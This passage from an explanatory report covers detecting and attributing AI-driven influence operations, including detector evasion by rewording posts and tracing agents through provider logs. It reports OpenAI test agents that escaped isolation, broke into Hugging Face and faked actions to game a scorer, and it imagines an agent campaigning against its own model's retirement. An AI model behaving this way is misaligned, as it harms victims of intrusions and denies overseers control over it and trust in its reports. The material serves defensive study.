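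A detector that looked for shared links was also perfect until the campaign stopped including them. With a language model, rewording posts, staggering them and leaving out links takes almost no extra effort, so Schroeder and colleagues are right about these simple detectors.

Comparing meaning worked much better. A second AI model turns each post into a vector, so that posts with similar meanings are close together even if they are in different languages. The detector then computes the same cosine similarity as before. It found every campaign that put out four posts a day, including those in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Agents would not have escaped it just by varying their wording.

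Patient campaigns were harder to detect. When the channels pushed a vague rumour once a day, the detector had an AUC of 0.87 or 0.94, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign. In the hardest case, catching 80% of the campaign's channels meant also flagging 16.6% of the real ones. These errors were unevenly spread across political groups. The detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, but none of the eight Israeli ones. It did worst on channels that relay the same news agencies or echo each other, whether or not they are honest.

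The experiment probably overstates how well the detectors work, because the invented channels had only two weeks of history, while real operators often use older accounts and learn from being caught. But a campaign that posts a vague rumour once a day may not persuade many people, so a detector that limits operators to that is still useful.

Swarms of the kind that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe may also be some way off. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues saw no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. The agent-run campaigns that officials described in September 2026 are a step towards autonomy, but they had sponsors. The paper describes four levels of AI capability and treats the highest, swarms that revise their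 own goals, as speculative. However, an AI system might not need to be that capable to influence people on its own behalf if many copies of it have the same leanings.

### When agents converge

Agents that nobody has told to hide may become more alike. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network of 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. They ran the simulation ten times, for 50 rounds each. They told some agents to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The rest played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election.

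The researchers varied how much the campaigning agents knew. In one version, they knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the most organised version, they also met privately every five rounds to review results and propose tactics, which a separate agent condensed into a joint strategy.

When the campaigners knew who their teammates were, the share of their reposts that went to each other rose from 83% to 96%. Meetings did not raise it further. Some agents explained that they were reposting a message because several teammates already had. The similarity of the posts that campaigners chose to repost rose from 0.27 when they had only a goal to 0.30 when they knew their teammates and 0.35 when they held meetings, compared with 0.11 for ordinary agents.

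Orlando and colleagues describe the agents as coordinating without human guidance, but this is true only of the tactics. People wrote the goal into the agents' instructions and decided who was on the team, so the campaigns in effect had a human sponsor who left the details to the agents. The experiment shows that agents need little management once someone wants a campaign, but it doesn't show whether they would start one that nobody wanted.

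The agents that knew only their goal matter most for detection. Their reposts were about two and a half times as similar as those of ordinary agents, even though they did not know who else was campaigning. They shared only their instructions, yet this increase was two thirds of the gap between ordinary agents and the most organised campaigners. If training gave copies of one AI system a shared preference, they might leave a similar trace without ever communicating. A detector could pick up the similarity but could not determine whether it came from an employer's orders or from training.

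In the simulation, campaigning agents' posts had an average text similarity of 0.86 to 0.91, against 0.61 to 0.64 for ordinary agents, which complicates the argument that swarms will be hard to spot. An operator who wants to hide a campaign can tell agents to vary their posts, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did. Agents that drift into a campaign without such instructions may not vary their posts, and so may be easier to find. The simulation is weak evidence for this, because it was small, had no moderators for the agents to evade, and included an instruction to promote one hashtag, which by itself makes posts more similar.

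Agents can act alike even when they have no common goal. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which 100 agents, again all running on one model, each imitated a different real channel, guided by its description and a few of its old posts. Nobody told these agents to work together. Yet their median coordination score, based on the meaning of their posts, was 6.1, about 40 times the real channels' median of 0.14 in the same week.

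The researchers then added a campaign to this simulated world. The meaning-based detector had caught this kind of campaign every time in the real data, but here it did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.6. To catch 80% of the campaign's channels, it also had to flag more than half of the 120 innocent ones. The campaign channels published more cover posts than in the earlier test, which made the task harder, but the main problem was that all the channels already looked coordinated, because the agents were reacting to the same news in the style of the same model.

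Real people who share an AI model would be less alike than this, because they ask for different things, edit what they get, and read different news. They also do not all use the same model. The factor of 40 is probably much too high for any existing platform, but the effect should grow as more people let AI draft their posts. It weakens the assumption behind coordination detection that accounts working together act more alike than unconnected ones, because unconnected people can look coordinated when they have asked the same model for help. Varied agents also weaken that assumption, since they can look independent while working together.

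Checking for AI writing would not solve this, even though a simple classifier could tell the simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96. The classifier picks up the model's style, so it identifies people who used AI, and by late 2026 that includes a great many who have never joined a campaign.

### Searching for an operation nobody has described

An investigator looking for an influence operation with no human sponsor would have no earlier case to learn from. Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), at Clemson University, designed a method for a similar situation, in which an analyst suspects that a topic contains an operation but does not know whose it is or how it behaves. Their paper, *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, appeared in a journal in 2025.

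The method starts with five weak warning signs: an empty profile, very few posts, text that other accounts repeat, unusual posting software, and an average of more than 100 posts a day. Many innocent accounts show at least one, so Smith and colleagues look for hashtags whose users show them unusually often. They keep the 40 most suspicious hashtags and then sort the accounts into one large group, presumed ordinary, and three small ones that may be coordinating.

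Bayes' theorem does the sorting:

P(group | signs, hashtags) ∝ P(signs, hashtags | group) × P(group)

The probability that an account belongs to a group is proportional to how typical its signs and hashtags are of that group, multiplied by the group's share of all accounts. Because operations make up a small share of accounts, the method moves an account out of the large group only when the evidence is strong.

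Smith and colleagues tested this on four Twitter topics, in which known operation accounts made up 0.05% to 0.3% of accounts. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged accounts that belong to an operation, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. The area was 0.90 for Chinese accounts posting about Xinjiang, 0.63 for those posting about Hong Kong, 0.31 for Iranian accounts discussing the 2020 US presidential debates, and 0.13 for Russian accounts posting about Black Lives Matter.

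Random guessing would have scored no more than 0.003 on any of them, so even the worst result was 76 times better than chance. That result would still have given an analyst mostly false leads. The method's results also varied so much between runs that the researchers had to average 20 or 40 runs to get these figures.

The method does not depend on an operation having a sponsor, but its warning signs are traits of hastily made accounts. Smith and colleagues chose these signs to steer the search away from authentic groups that happen to coordinate. If an agent wrote posts for real people with long-established profiles, most of those accounts would probably end up in the large group.

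### Why most flags are wrong

Operation accounts are so rare that even an excellent detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to an operation, and a detector catches 90% of the operation's accounts while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest. It flags 900 of the operation's accounts and 9,999 of the other 9,999,000, so only about 8% of the accounts it flags belong to the operation.

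If the agents start varying their posts and the catch rate falls to 30%, the number of false alarms stays the same because ordinary users have not changed. Only 3% of the flagged accounts then belong to the operation. Loosening the threshold would catch more of the operation but also raise the number of false alarms.

| Accounts searched | Operation accounts | Catch rate | Operation accounts flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
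|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 9,999 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 90% | 270 | 100 | 73% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 30% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

If the detector catches 90% of the accounts it is looking for, it can wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary account in 11,000 for half of its flags on the full platform to be right.

A better solution is to search where operations are more common, as the lower rows of the table show. If an investigator looks only at 100,000 accounts that discuss one topic, and 300 of them belong to an operation, 73% of the flags are correct at the higher catch rate and 47% at the lower one. That 0.3% share of operation accounts matches the Xinjiang data.

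To narrow the search like this, analysts have to guess the topic. They know roughly which subjects interest the Russian or Chinese government. For an AI system that acts for nobody, they could start with debates about AI regulation or about retiring a particular model, but the system might be promoting something they would never think to check.

False alarms also take less work to review than one would expect from the totals, because they come in clusters. A reviewer who recognises that 400 flagged accounts belong to a fan club can dismiss them all at once. If the platform suspended flagged accounts automatically, it would wrongly suspend all 400.

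### Campaigns and sincere movements

Even with better thresholds and fewer false alarms, the method could not tell a campaign from a sincere movement, because it finds coordination regardless of who or what directs it. Mannocci and colleagues explain that most detectors work from people's visible actions, while their identities and intentions are often hidden. Detecting coordination therefore does not show whether accounts are authentic or harmful, and inauthentic accounts are not always the harmful ones. Protesters in the Arab Spring hid their names to escape reprisals, while some hate groups organise openly.

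In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organised to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not plan to attend, which inflated the expected turnout and left rows of empty seats. Although the teenagers had coordinated and misled the campaign, Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behavior, because it involved no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's users.

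Tight timing can also mislead researchers, who sometimes treat it as a sign that someone planned the activity. In the real Telegram data that Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected, channels passed on one in ten forwarded posts within about two minutes of publication, as one might expect during a war.

When a campaign succeeds, its accounts become even harder to tell apart from ordinary ones. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis let some ordinary agents in their simulation read the campaign's channels, 15 ordinary channels in each of two runs began restating its story in their own words. Most of the 15 belonged to agents that followed the campaign directly. The detector flagged 11 of the 15. Real people won over by a real campaign might also look like members of it, although they would mean what they said.

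Pacheco and colleagues found an early example of software writing for real people when they looked for accounts that had posted the same sequences of hashtags on 22 October 2018. The largest cluster contained 404 accounts, all of which had posted through an app called Backfire Trump. Whenever gun violence killed someone, the app sent the president tweets on its users' behalf calling for stricter gun laws. The detector had correctly grouped messages with a common source. One could call the result an automated petition or an attempt to make a movement look bigger than it was, depending on what the account holders knew and wanted.

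Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious clusters by hand. This is often enough to recognise an advertisement for an online casino, as another cluster from the same day turned out to be. But reading the posts will not show whether 404 people each installed an app or one operator opened 404 accounts. To determine that, an investigator needs records of who signed up, from where, and who paid.

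## Tracing an AI agent to the account that runs it

Influence operations depend on ordinary companies for internet connections, devices, website names, servers and usually money, and those companies keep records of their customers. Investigators follow the records from one company to the next until they reach a person or an organisation. An AI agent leaves most of the same records as a human operator, because it has to run on a computer that somebody owns or rents. The company whose model it uses often has a record too.

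| Record | Who holds it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses and devices | Platforms | Which accounts share a connection or a machine |
| Domain names | The company that sold the name | The email address, phone number and payment behind a website |
| Hosting | The company that runs the server | Which websites share a server, and who rents it |
| Payments | Banks, card companies, advertising platforms | Who paid |
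| Model calls | The model provider | Which account sent text to the model, and when |

### Following domains and servers

In July 2024 the US Justice Department described a network of 968 X accounts, many of them posing as Americans, that spread Russian government positions. The software that created the accounts needed email addresses to register them, so the people behind it bought two domain names from an American company and ran their own email servers on them. CyberScoop reported that investigators traced the buyers' email addresses and phone numbers to a person. According to court documents, the deputy editor-in-chief of the state broadcaster RT had organised the software's development, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, led the group that used it, with the Kremlin's approval and money.

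The domain records alone could not have established that last part, because they record who bought a domain, not who approved the plan. But they gave the government a legal case. According to the department, the FSB's use of American domains broke a law on economic sanctions, and the payments for them broke money-laundering laws. An AI agent that bought a domain with its operator's card would probably break none of these laws, so the police might have no grounds for a warrant.

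Researchers outside government can follow part of the trail. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) connects one Russian network to more than 300 websites, many of which pose as local news outlets. Thirty-five sites aimed at Americans were registered on the same day. Most of them used a service that hides a website's server, but Recorded Future, a security company, judged that they almost certainly shared a single IP address. Another of the network's sites was at a Russian IP address that almost certainly also hosted personal projects of John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow. Recorded Future thinks he very likely operates the network with support from Russian military intelligence.

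One shared server is weak evidence, because hosting companies often put unrelated customers on the same machine. Investigators therefore look for several links. For *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia's electoral information space* (2026), the research group DFRLab checked pro-Russian websites in Armenia for shared advertising accounts, tracking identifiers and developers as well as shared hosting.

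All of these links can exist without a human sponsor. If an AI agent had set up the 35 American sites on its own initiative, they could still have shared a registration date and a server, and tracing the server would have led to whoever rented it. Investigators used to human operations might then have assumed that this person planned the campaign.

### Two halves of the evidence

Using an agent adds the last record in the table, the model provider's log. Many of the most capable agents run on a model that a provider hosts. The agent's software may be on a laptop or a rented server, but it has to send text to the provider for each decision it needs from the model. The provider can log the text, the reply, the time and the customer's account.

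Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, explain why this record is hard to use. The people an agent affects can see what it does, and perhaps which profile or internet address it uses, but not which company's model it runs on or which customer is paying. The provider can see the customer and the text the model receives and produces, but not what the agent does with the model's replies, so neither side alone can connect the agent's actions to the customer. A provider that receives the complaint "an agent is harassing me" cannot tell which of its many simultaneous sessions to look at.

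A provider may be able to trace an offending post by searching its logs for the post's words, if the agent published exactly what the model wrote. But agents also click, buy things and operate other software, and those actions may leave no distinctive text to search for.

Investigators can already trace an agent to its account by hand, using company records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this is good enough for single incidents, but they worry that agents will cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

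"Agent attribution" means finding the operator responsible for something an agent did. It is narrower than attribution in the usual sense because it identifies the operator but doesn't establish whether anyone ordered the act. The method for doing this was designed for operators who meant no harm. In one example, a company tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that guilt-inducing messages work, and escalates until it is harassing customers.

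### Marking what the agent reads

The method is to give the agent distinctive text to read, then search for that text in the provider's logs. Suppose a platform thinks an account arguing about an AI law is an agent, and has good reason to find out who runs it.

1. The platform replies to the account and includes a marker, such as a made-up reference code. If the agent doesn't accept replies, investigators leave the marker on a page or in a file that they expect it to visit, and set up an alert for when it does.
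2. The platform notes when the agent read the marker and allows a margin on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks. It sends the marker and this time window to every provider taking part.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in the window. The search stays quick because it covers a few minutes of logs and not the whole archive.
4. A provider that finds a match identifies the account. It can warn the customer, slow the agent down or suspend it, or pass the details on for an investigation.

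Other customers' conversations stay with the provider. If investigators put the marker somewhere the agent never goes, they miss the agent but do not accuse anyone else.

The providers' side of this worked very well in tests with plain markers. Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they had put into a conversation and every random identifier that reached the model in a set of web-hacking exercises. Getting the marker to the model intact is harder. A voice agent may mishear a code, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before the main model sees it. When a language model first extracted the content of web pages, the most durable visible markers still reached the main model more than 60% of the time.

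For agents that process text in this way, the researchers designed markers based on meaning. In a phone call, the marker might be a combination of the caller's mood, subject and habits of speech. Investigators choose *k* such properties at random from a longer list and work them into what the agent will hear or read. A classifier then estimates which properties appear in each session in the provider's logs. A session matches if

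|F ∩ K| ≥ m

K is the set of properties the investigators chose, F is the set the classifier found in the session, and m is the number that must appear in both. Many callers are angry, but few have the same five unusual traits in the same few minutes. If each property appeared by chance in 10% of sessions, independently of the others, about 0.9% of innocent sessions would contain at least three of the five.

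Real properties are not independent, so Chocron and colleagues measured the error rates. They planted five properties each time.

| What the agent read | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Web-hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

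These rates are good enough to produce a list of suspects, but not to identify one customer. If 10,000 conversations were active in the window, a false match rate of 1.5% would put about 150 innocent ones on the list. If the agent kept talking long enough, investigators could repeat the test with a new random set of properties and keep only the accounts that matched both times. If the errors were independent, this would leave about two innocent accounts and still catch the right one 93% of the time.

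The method may also work less well in practice than it did in the experiments. The conversations were synthetic, and the researchers did not test any provider's live service. In two of the three settings, the marked material was longer than the unmarked material, which gave the classifier more data. The false match rate for the hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions.

Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authorised bodies with a legitimate basis, to keep a record of each request, and to review matches before acting on them. They say a platform's abuse team could qualify as an authorised body, so a request would not always require a suspected crime. Harassment would be an obvious basis for a request, but polite, lawful arguments posted by an agent from a labelled account would be a much weaker one. A provider that identified the operator of such an agent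 on request could expose people for their politics.

### How two companies found they had the same incident

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It is an unusually well-documented case of investigators tracing agents to an organisation that had not told them to break in, though it was not an influence operation.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows how much the victim could establish alone. The company had detected and contained the intrusion, used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and reported the matter to the police. It had concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible from start to finish, but it did not know which model the agents used, or whether a provider hosted that model or the attacker was running an open-weight one.

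The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had its own evidence but did not connect it to Hugging Face. As early as May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. In late June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to an earlier run of the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI acknowledges in its August technical report that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

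On 17 July, after reading about the break-in, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's security team to agents misbehaving on OpenAI's own systems, but the team still saw no connection to Hugging Face.

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the agents to the attack on 20 July through three matching details. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The next day, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

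About a week after the break-in ended, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI contacted it about the credentials, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). An OpenAI spokeswoman told Reuters that the article contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. OpenAI's own technical report later gave much the same dates.

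Chocron and colleagues cite the incident as an example of the gap they describe. It mostly fits, although Hugging Face might eventually have used the server name to identify OpenAI without help. A marker could have been quicker, but only if OpenAI had searched its internal test logs. A provider that searched only its customers' accounts would have found nothing, because no customer was involved.

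The storage account belonged to an uninvolved person whose login details had been exposed online. The agents had also used the exposed credentials of several Hugging Face users. An investigator who stopped at the first account holder in the logs would have accused the wrong person.

### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face had reported a crime, and its evidence was consistent with a hostile attacker. Investigators needed records from inside OpenAI to learn that nobody had intended the break-in.

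The fullest outside account of the agents' reasons is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but roughly 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

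Many of the agents in OpenAI's test had impossible tasks, because the software flaw they were told to exploit could not be used as the task required. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

Other accounts differ from METR's. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes an attempt to cheat the evaluation. METR's explanation is the most convincing, because the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way, so more answers would not have helped them. But OpenAI had not set up that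 check, and the answers they had would have earned full marks.

METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. There was so much material that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. At least 96 of the transcripts contained actions that the agents in them had faked. In the cases METR saw, these agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but the faked actions show that an agent's own record of events can be wrong.

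The trace led to OpenAI, which ran the agents, but it found nobody who wanted the break-in at Hugging Face. Uncertainty about what the agents were trying to get there does not change this. Their instructions told them to use only one specified flaw, and OpenAI describes their actions as unintended. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI was still the right organisation to find because, as the operator, it could stop the tests and lock away the model, which it did.

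An influence operation would usually be harder to trace than this break-in. The victim of a break-in has detailed logs and good reason to study them, and police can investigate the crime. OpenAI also had the other half of the evidence and chose to disclose its role in the incident. When an agent persuades people lawfully, there may be no victim keeping logs, and the agent's operator may never learn that anyone is trying to trace it.

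### Where the trail is incomplete

An operator who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no records with a model provider. Recorded Future found evidence that the Russian network behind the 300 websites did this, writing articles with its own modified copies of Meta's Llama 3. Recorded Future could still group the sites by their servers and registrations. Many operators of open-weight models pay another company to host them, and that company can search its logs as any other provider can.

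Some agents use several providers. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer, did this. A marker can still identify an account at whichever provider receives it, but each provider has only part of the agent's history. Someone would have to combine the providers' logs to learn how the agent came to act as it did.

Tracing is least informative when the accounts belong to the people using them. If a thousand people write to their representatives at an AI system's suggestion, a perfect trace would identify a thousand customers, each with their own account, device and bank card, but none of them would be running an operation.

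Agents could also carry identification, so that investigators would not have to trace them afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends verifiable identifiers with non-transferable credentials that expire and specify what the agent may do and on whose behalf. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said such schemes were at an early stage, with too little evidence to judge whether they would work at scale. An identifier would lead investigators to the operator faster than a marker would. However, the person it identifies may have authorised the agent without authorising what it did, and a record of the agent's permissions could help that person show this.

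A trace that stops at the operator can still help end the activity. A provider can suspend the account, a hosting company can shut down the server, and a registrar can cancel the domain without knowing whether anyone intended the campaign. If an agent has kept running on a rented server after its operator lost track of it, the person paying for the server may not know about the campaign until the hosting company contacts them.

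## Reasoning from evidence to a named sponsor

Tracing an agent can lead investigators to whoever rents the server or pays for the model. To name a sponsor, they also have to infer who wanted the campaign, usually without having seen an order or a contract. Pamment and Smith (2022) set out a method for this in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, a report for a NATO-accredited research centre and a research centre on hybrid threats. Microsoft, Recorded Future and the EEAS have all drawn on it, according to *Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (Palmertz, 2025).

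The method assumes that a sponsor exists. Pamment and Smith say that the term "influence operation" implies that one or more actors planned the activity to serve someone's interests, such as those of a hostile state. This assumption is reasonable for troll farms, but it leads analysts to begin by asking which actor was responsible, and they may never ask whether the activity had a sponsor.

### Sorting the evidence

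Pamment and Smith sort evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence consists of digital traces, such as internet addresses. Behavioural evidence is about how the operators work, including when their accounts post and how those accounts amplify each other. Contextual evidence covers the content, the political situation and the likely motive, including who benefits (*cui bono*).

Analysts can get each kind of evidence from open sources, companies' private data or classified intelligence. They also assess, on legal and ethical grounds, whether and how to publish a conclusion.

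| | Open sources | Company data | Classified intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Website ownership, internet addresses, business ties | Sign-up and connection records | Intercepted signals, company data obtained by warrant |
| Behavioural | Patterns of posting, sharing and following | The same, with more extensive platform data | The same, with intercepts and human sources |
| Contextual | Content, language, politics, who benefits | The same, with data on earlier takedowns | The same, with secret political assessments |
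| Legal and ethical | Lawsuits, research ethics, danger to the researcher | Privacy, commercial and political interests | Privacy, political interests, strategy towards the actor |

The factor in the last row can change what the public learns. In April 2020 the EEAS reportedly softened a report on Covid-19 disinformation after diplomatic pressure from Beijing.

Most published attributions depend on a few companies' private data. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations and found that 26 repeated someone else's attribution, while only 19 made their own. Ten reports stated a confidence level, high in eight and medium in two. If a platform gets an attribution wrong, outside researchers will often repeat the error because they cannot see the data behind it.

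Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) adapts the framework for a company's analysts. It keeps the three kinds of evidence but drops classified sources, and its table has no legal and ethical row. It also defines three levels of confidence, borrowed from US intelligence agencies:

- High confidence generally means that the judgement rests on good information, though it may still be wrong.
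- Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating.
- Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated.

These levels grade the information analysts have, but not whether the analysts considered every explanation, so analysts with good records could still confidently answer the wrong question.

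### A Russian campaign worked through

In January 2026 the NATO centre and Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications published *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), which tests the framework on Russian campaigns. Its fullest example is a campaign that portrayed Ukraine as hopelessly corrupt.

Analysts began with more than 130,000 messages about corruption from the second half of 2023. They picked out 86 "information incidents", each a cluster of at least six messages on one theme, such as the claim that Ukraine resells Western weapons. Then they assessed each kind of evidence.

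The technical evidence included Telegram channels that reposted the same material within one to three minutes of each other. Many of the posts came from a single channel. Monitoring software also identified 223 bots and 462 sources affiliated with Russia. The analysts had moderate to high confidence in this evidence.

Confidence in the behavioural evidence was high. Some channels imitated local Ukrainian news outlets. In one incident, 11 accounts left 19 nearly identical comments on Ukrainian media pages, and the wording matched templates from a Telegram channel called Digital Army of Russia.

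They also had high confidence in the contextual evidence. The messages echoed Russian state media, and their number rose after President Volodymyr Zelenskyy visited the United States in December 2023.

To describe how much the Russian state had done, the analysts used a scale that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks.

| Stage | The state's part in the operation |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Helps to stop it |
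| Prohibited but inadequate | Wants to stop it but lacks the laws, skills or tools |
| Ignored | Knows about it and does nothing |
| Encouraged | Encourages the third parties who run it, as a matter of policy |
| Shaped | Gives those third parties some support, such as informal coordination |
| Coordinated | Coordinates third parties and helps them, often in secret |
| Ordered | Has proxies run it on the state's behalf |
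| Rogue-conducted | Officials run it without their government's approval |
| Executed or integrated | Controls it directly, using the state's own staff and resources |

Smith, Pamment and colleagues placed the campaign between "shaped" and "coordinated", with at least 80% confidence. They did not go higher because they had no payment records, contracts or proof of direct command.

The analysts were probably right about Russia. The comment templates are the best evidence, because they connect the accounts to a channel that regularly gives people instructions for spreading such messages. The contextual evidence deserves a lower rating than it got. The analysts had classed the incidents as pro-Kremlin partly because the messages matched the Kremlin's, so they could expect to find later that the messages mirrored Russian propaganda. Corruption was also one of Ukrainians' main worries, and many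 people with no link to Moscow had reasons to complain about it.

The analysts concluded that their evidence ruled out "purely organic or rogue-actor explanations", meaning a spontaneous campaign or one run by officials acting alone. Those were sensible alternatives to test for a campaign from 2023. For a campaign from late 2026, an analyst would also need to test whether an AI system ran it without a human sponsor.

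### Technical and behavioural evidence without a sponsor

Technical evidence can identify a campaign's operator even if nobody ordered the campaign, but it rarely identifies the sponsor when there is one. Pamment and Smith point out that a platform's technical data cannot connect a public relations firm to its client, and that this takes outside evidence such as financial trails or private messages.

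If a campaign had no sponsor, that outside evidence would not exist, and investigators would find no payments for the work or instructions to do it. In the Ukrainian case, the analysts decided that missing payment records did not weaken their conclusion, which was fair because other evidence pointed to Russia. In a sponsorless case, the lack of payment records could be the most important finding, but the framework gives analysts no way to count it as evidence for any conclusion.

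Technical similarities can also point to the wrong organisation. Twitter (2018) admitted in a correction that it had misidentified 228 accounts as connected to Russia. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that the accounts had several things in common with those of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, including a fairly obscure phone provider. An unknown group in Venezuela turned out to be running them. By then researchers had used the mistaken attribution in their work. Clemson University researchers said that an apparent surge in the troll farm's activity in mid-2017 had never happened.

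Twitter could correct this error because it kept investigating and found a better explanation. It also found initial signs of the Russian troll farm in a second group, of 33 accounts, but later attributed them to a commercial entity from Venezuela. In both cases, the better explanation was another group of people, which is what investigators were looking for.

Behavioural evidence has a similar weakness. Analysts often record an operation's techniques using DISARM, a catalogue of about 391 behaviours, and compare them with those of earlier campaigns. This works if operators have habits that their rivals do not copy. But researchers have published detailed descriptions of Russian methods, and an AI agent that had learned from them could produce a campaign that looked Russian without anyone intending to frame Russia.

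Analysts also used to treat skill and scale as signs of a wealthy sponsor. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse of its Claude models, sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. A political hacker using stolen access keys, a criminal group and a Russian espionage operation had each attacked many victims at once, which a year earlier would have taken teams of skilled people.

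Anthropic drew this conclusion from cyberattacks, but its influence cases support it too. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. That output might once have suggested a government with a large staff. Little of it reached real readers, so it is better evidence that AI helps people publish in bulk than that it helps them persuade.

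Anthropic thinks states now differ from smaller groups mainly in their intent. Analysts therefore rely more on contextual evidence, which is the evidence most likely to mislead them when a campaign has no sponsor.

### Who benefits?

Asking who benefits is a good way to find suspects. If a campaign praises Russia's foreign policy, it makes sense to look at Russia early. But analysts go wrong when they also treat the answer as evidence that the suspect did it, because people often benefit from things they had no part in.

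Pamment and Smith warn that the question can mislead, since an actor can design a campaign to look like someone else's. Microsoft adds that several countries often have similar priorities. Both warnings are about confusing one human sponsor with another. If an AI system runs a campaign on its own behalf, there is no human sponsor to find, but an analyst could still blame a bystander, even one that no rival has framed.

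Suppose an AI agent campaigns, unprompted, to stop a company from retiring the model it runs on. Many customers would pay to keep the model, so the company's shareholders might gain if it were kept, as might a government that wants a strong domestic AI industry. An analyst who asked who benefits would probably suspect the shareholders or someone inside the company. If the company also hosted the model, the technical trail would lead to its servers. Both kinds of evidence would follow from the company's ownership of the model, so they would corroborate each other less than they seemed to.

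The ordinary behavior of an uninvolved government can look like evidence that it supports a campaign. Smith, Pamment and colleagues suggest that officials repeating a campaign's message, and the message fitting the state's political aims, could be evidence that the state encouraged it. But politicians repeat helpful arguments whatever their source. For the next stage, "shaped", one possible sign is that the campaign's message changes as the state's message does. An agent that reads the news and adapts its posts to current events could follow a government's message without any contact with it, so a government could be placed halfway up the scale by coincidence.

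A campaign with no state behind it could also be rated lower on the scale. Every stage describes what some state did, even if it only failed to stop the operation. If the agent ran on a server in the Netherlands and Dutch officials knew but did not act, an analyst would rate the campaign "ignored". That rating might be accurate, but it would describe the Dutch response without explaining why the campaign began.

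The case of the French agency shows how a careful investigator can handle this. The agency's sites carried 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, which typically supported the Congolese government's position on mineral deals and on its conflict with Rwanda. The government stood to benefit, but a mining company or a rich supporter might have wanted the same articles. Anthropic reported only that one or more customers with a stake in the conflict might have been involved. It could not confirm who had paid, and it found no evidence that any government had directed the work.

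The agency also rewrote the same news stories with opposite political slants for different audiences, so asking who benefited from the whole network would have produced a list of people who opposed each other. That list made sense once Anthropic had identified a business that changed sides depending on who was paying.

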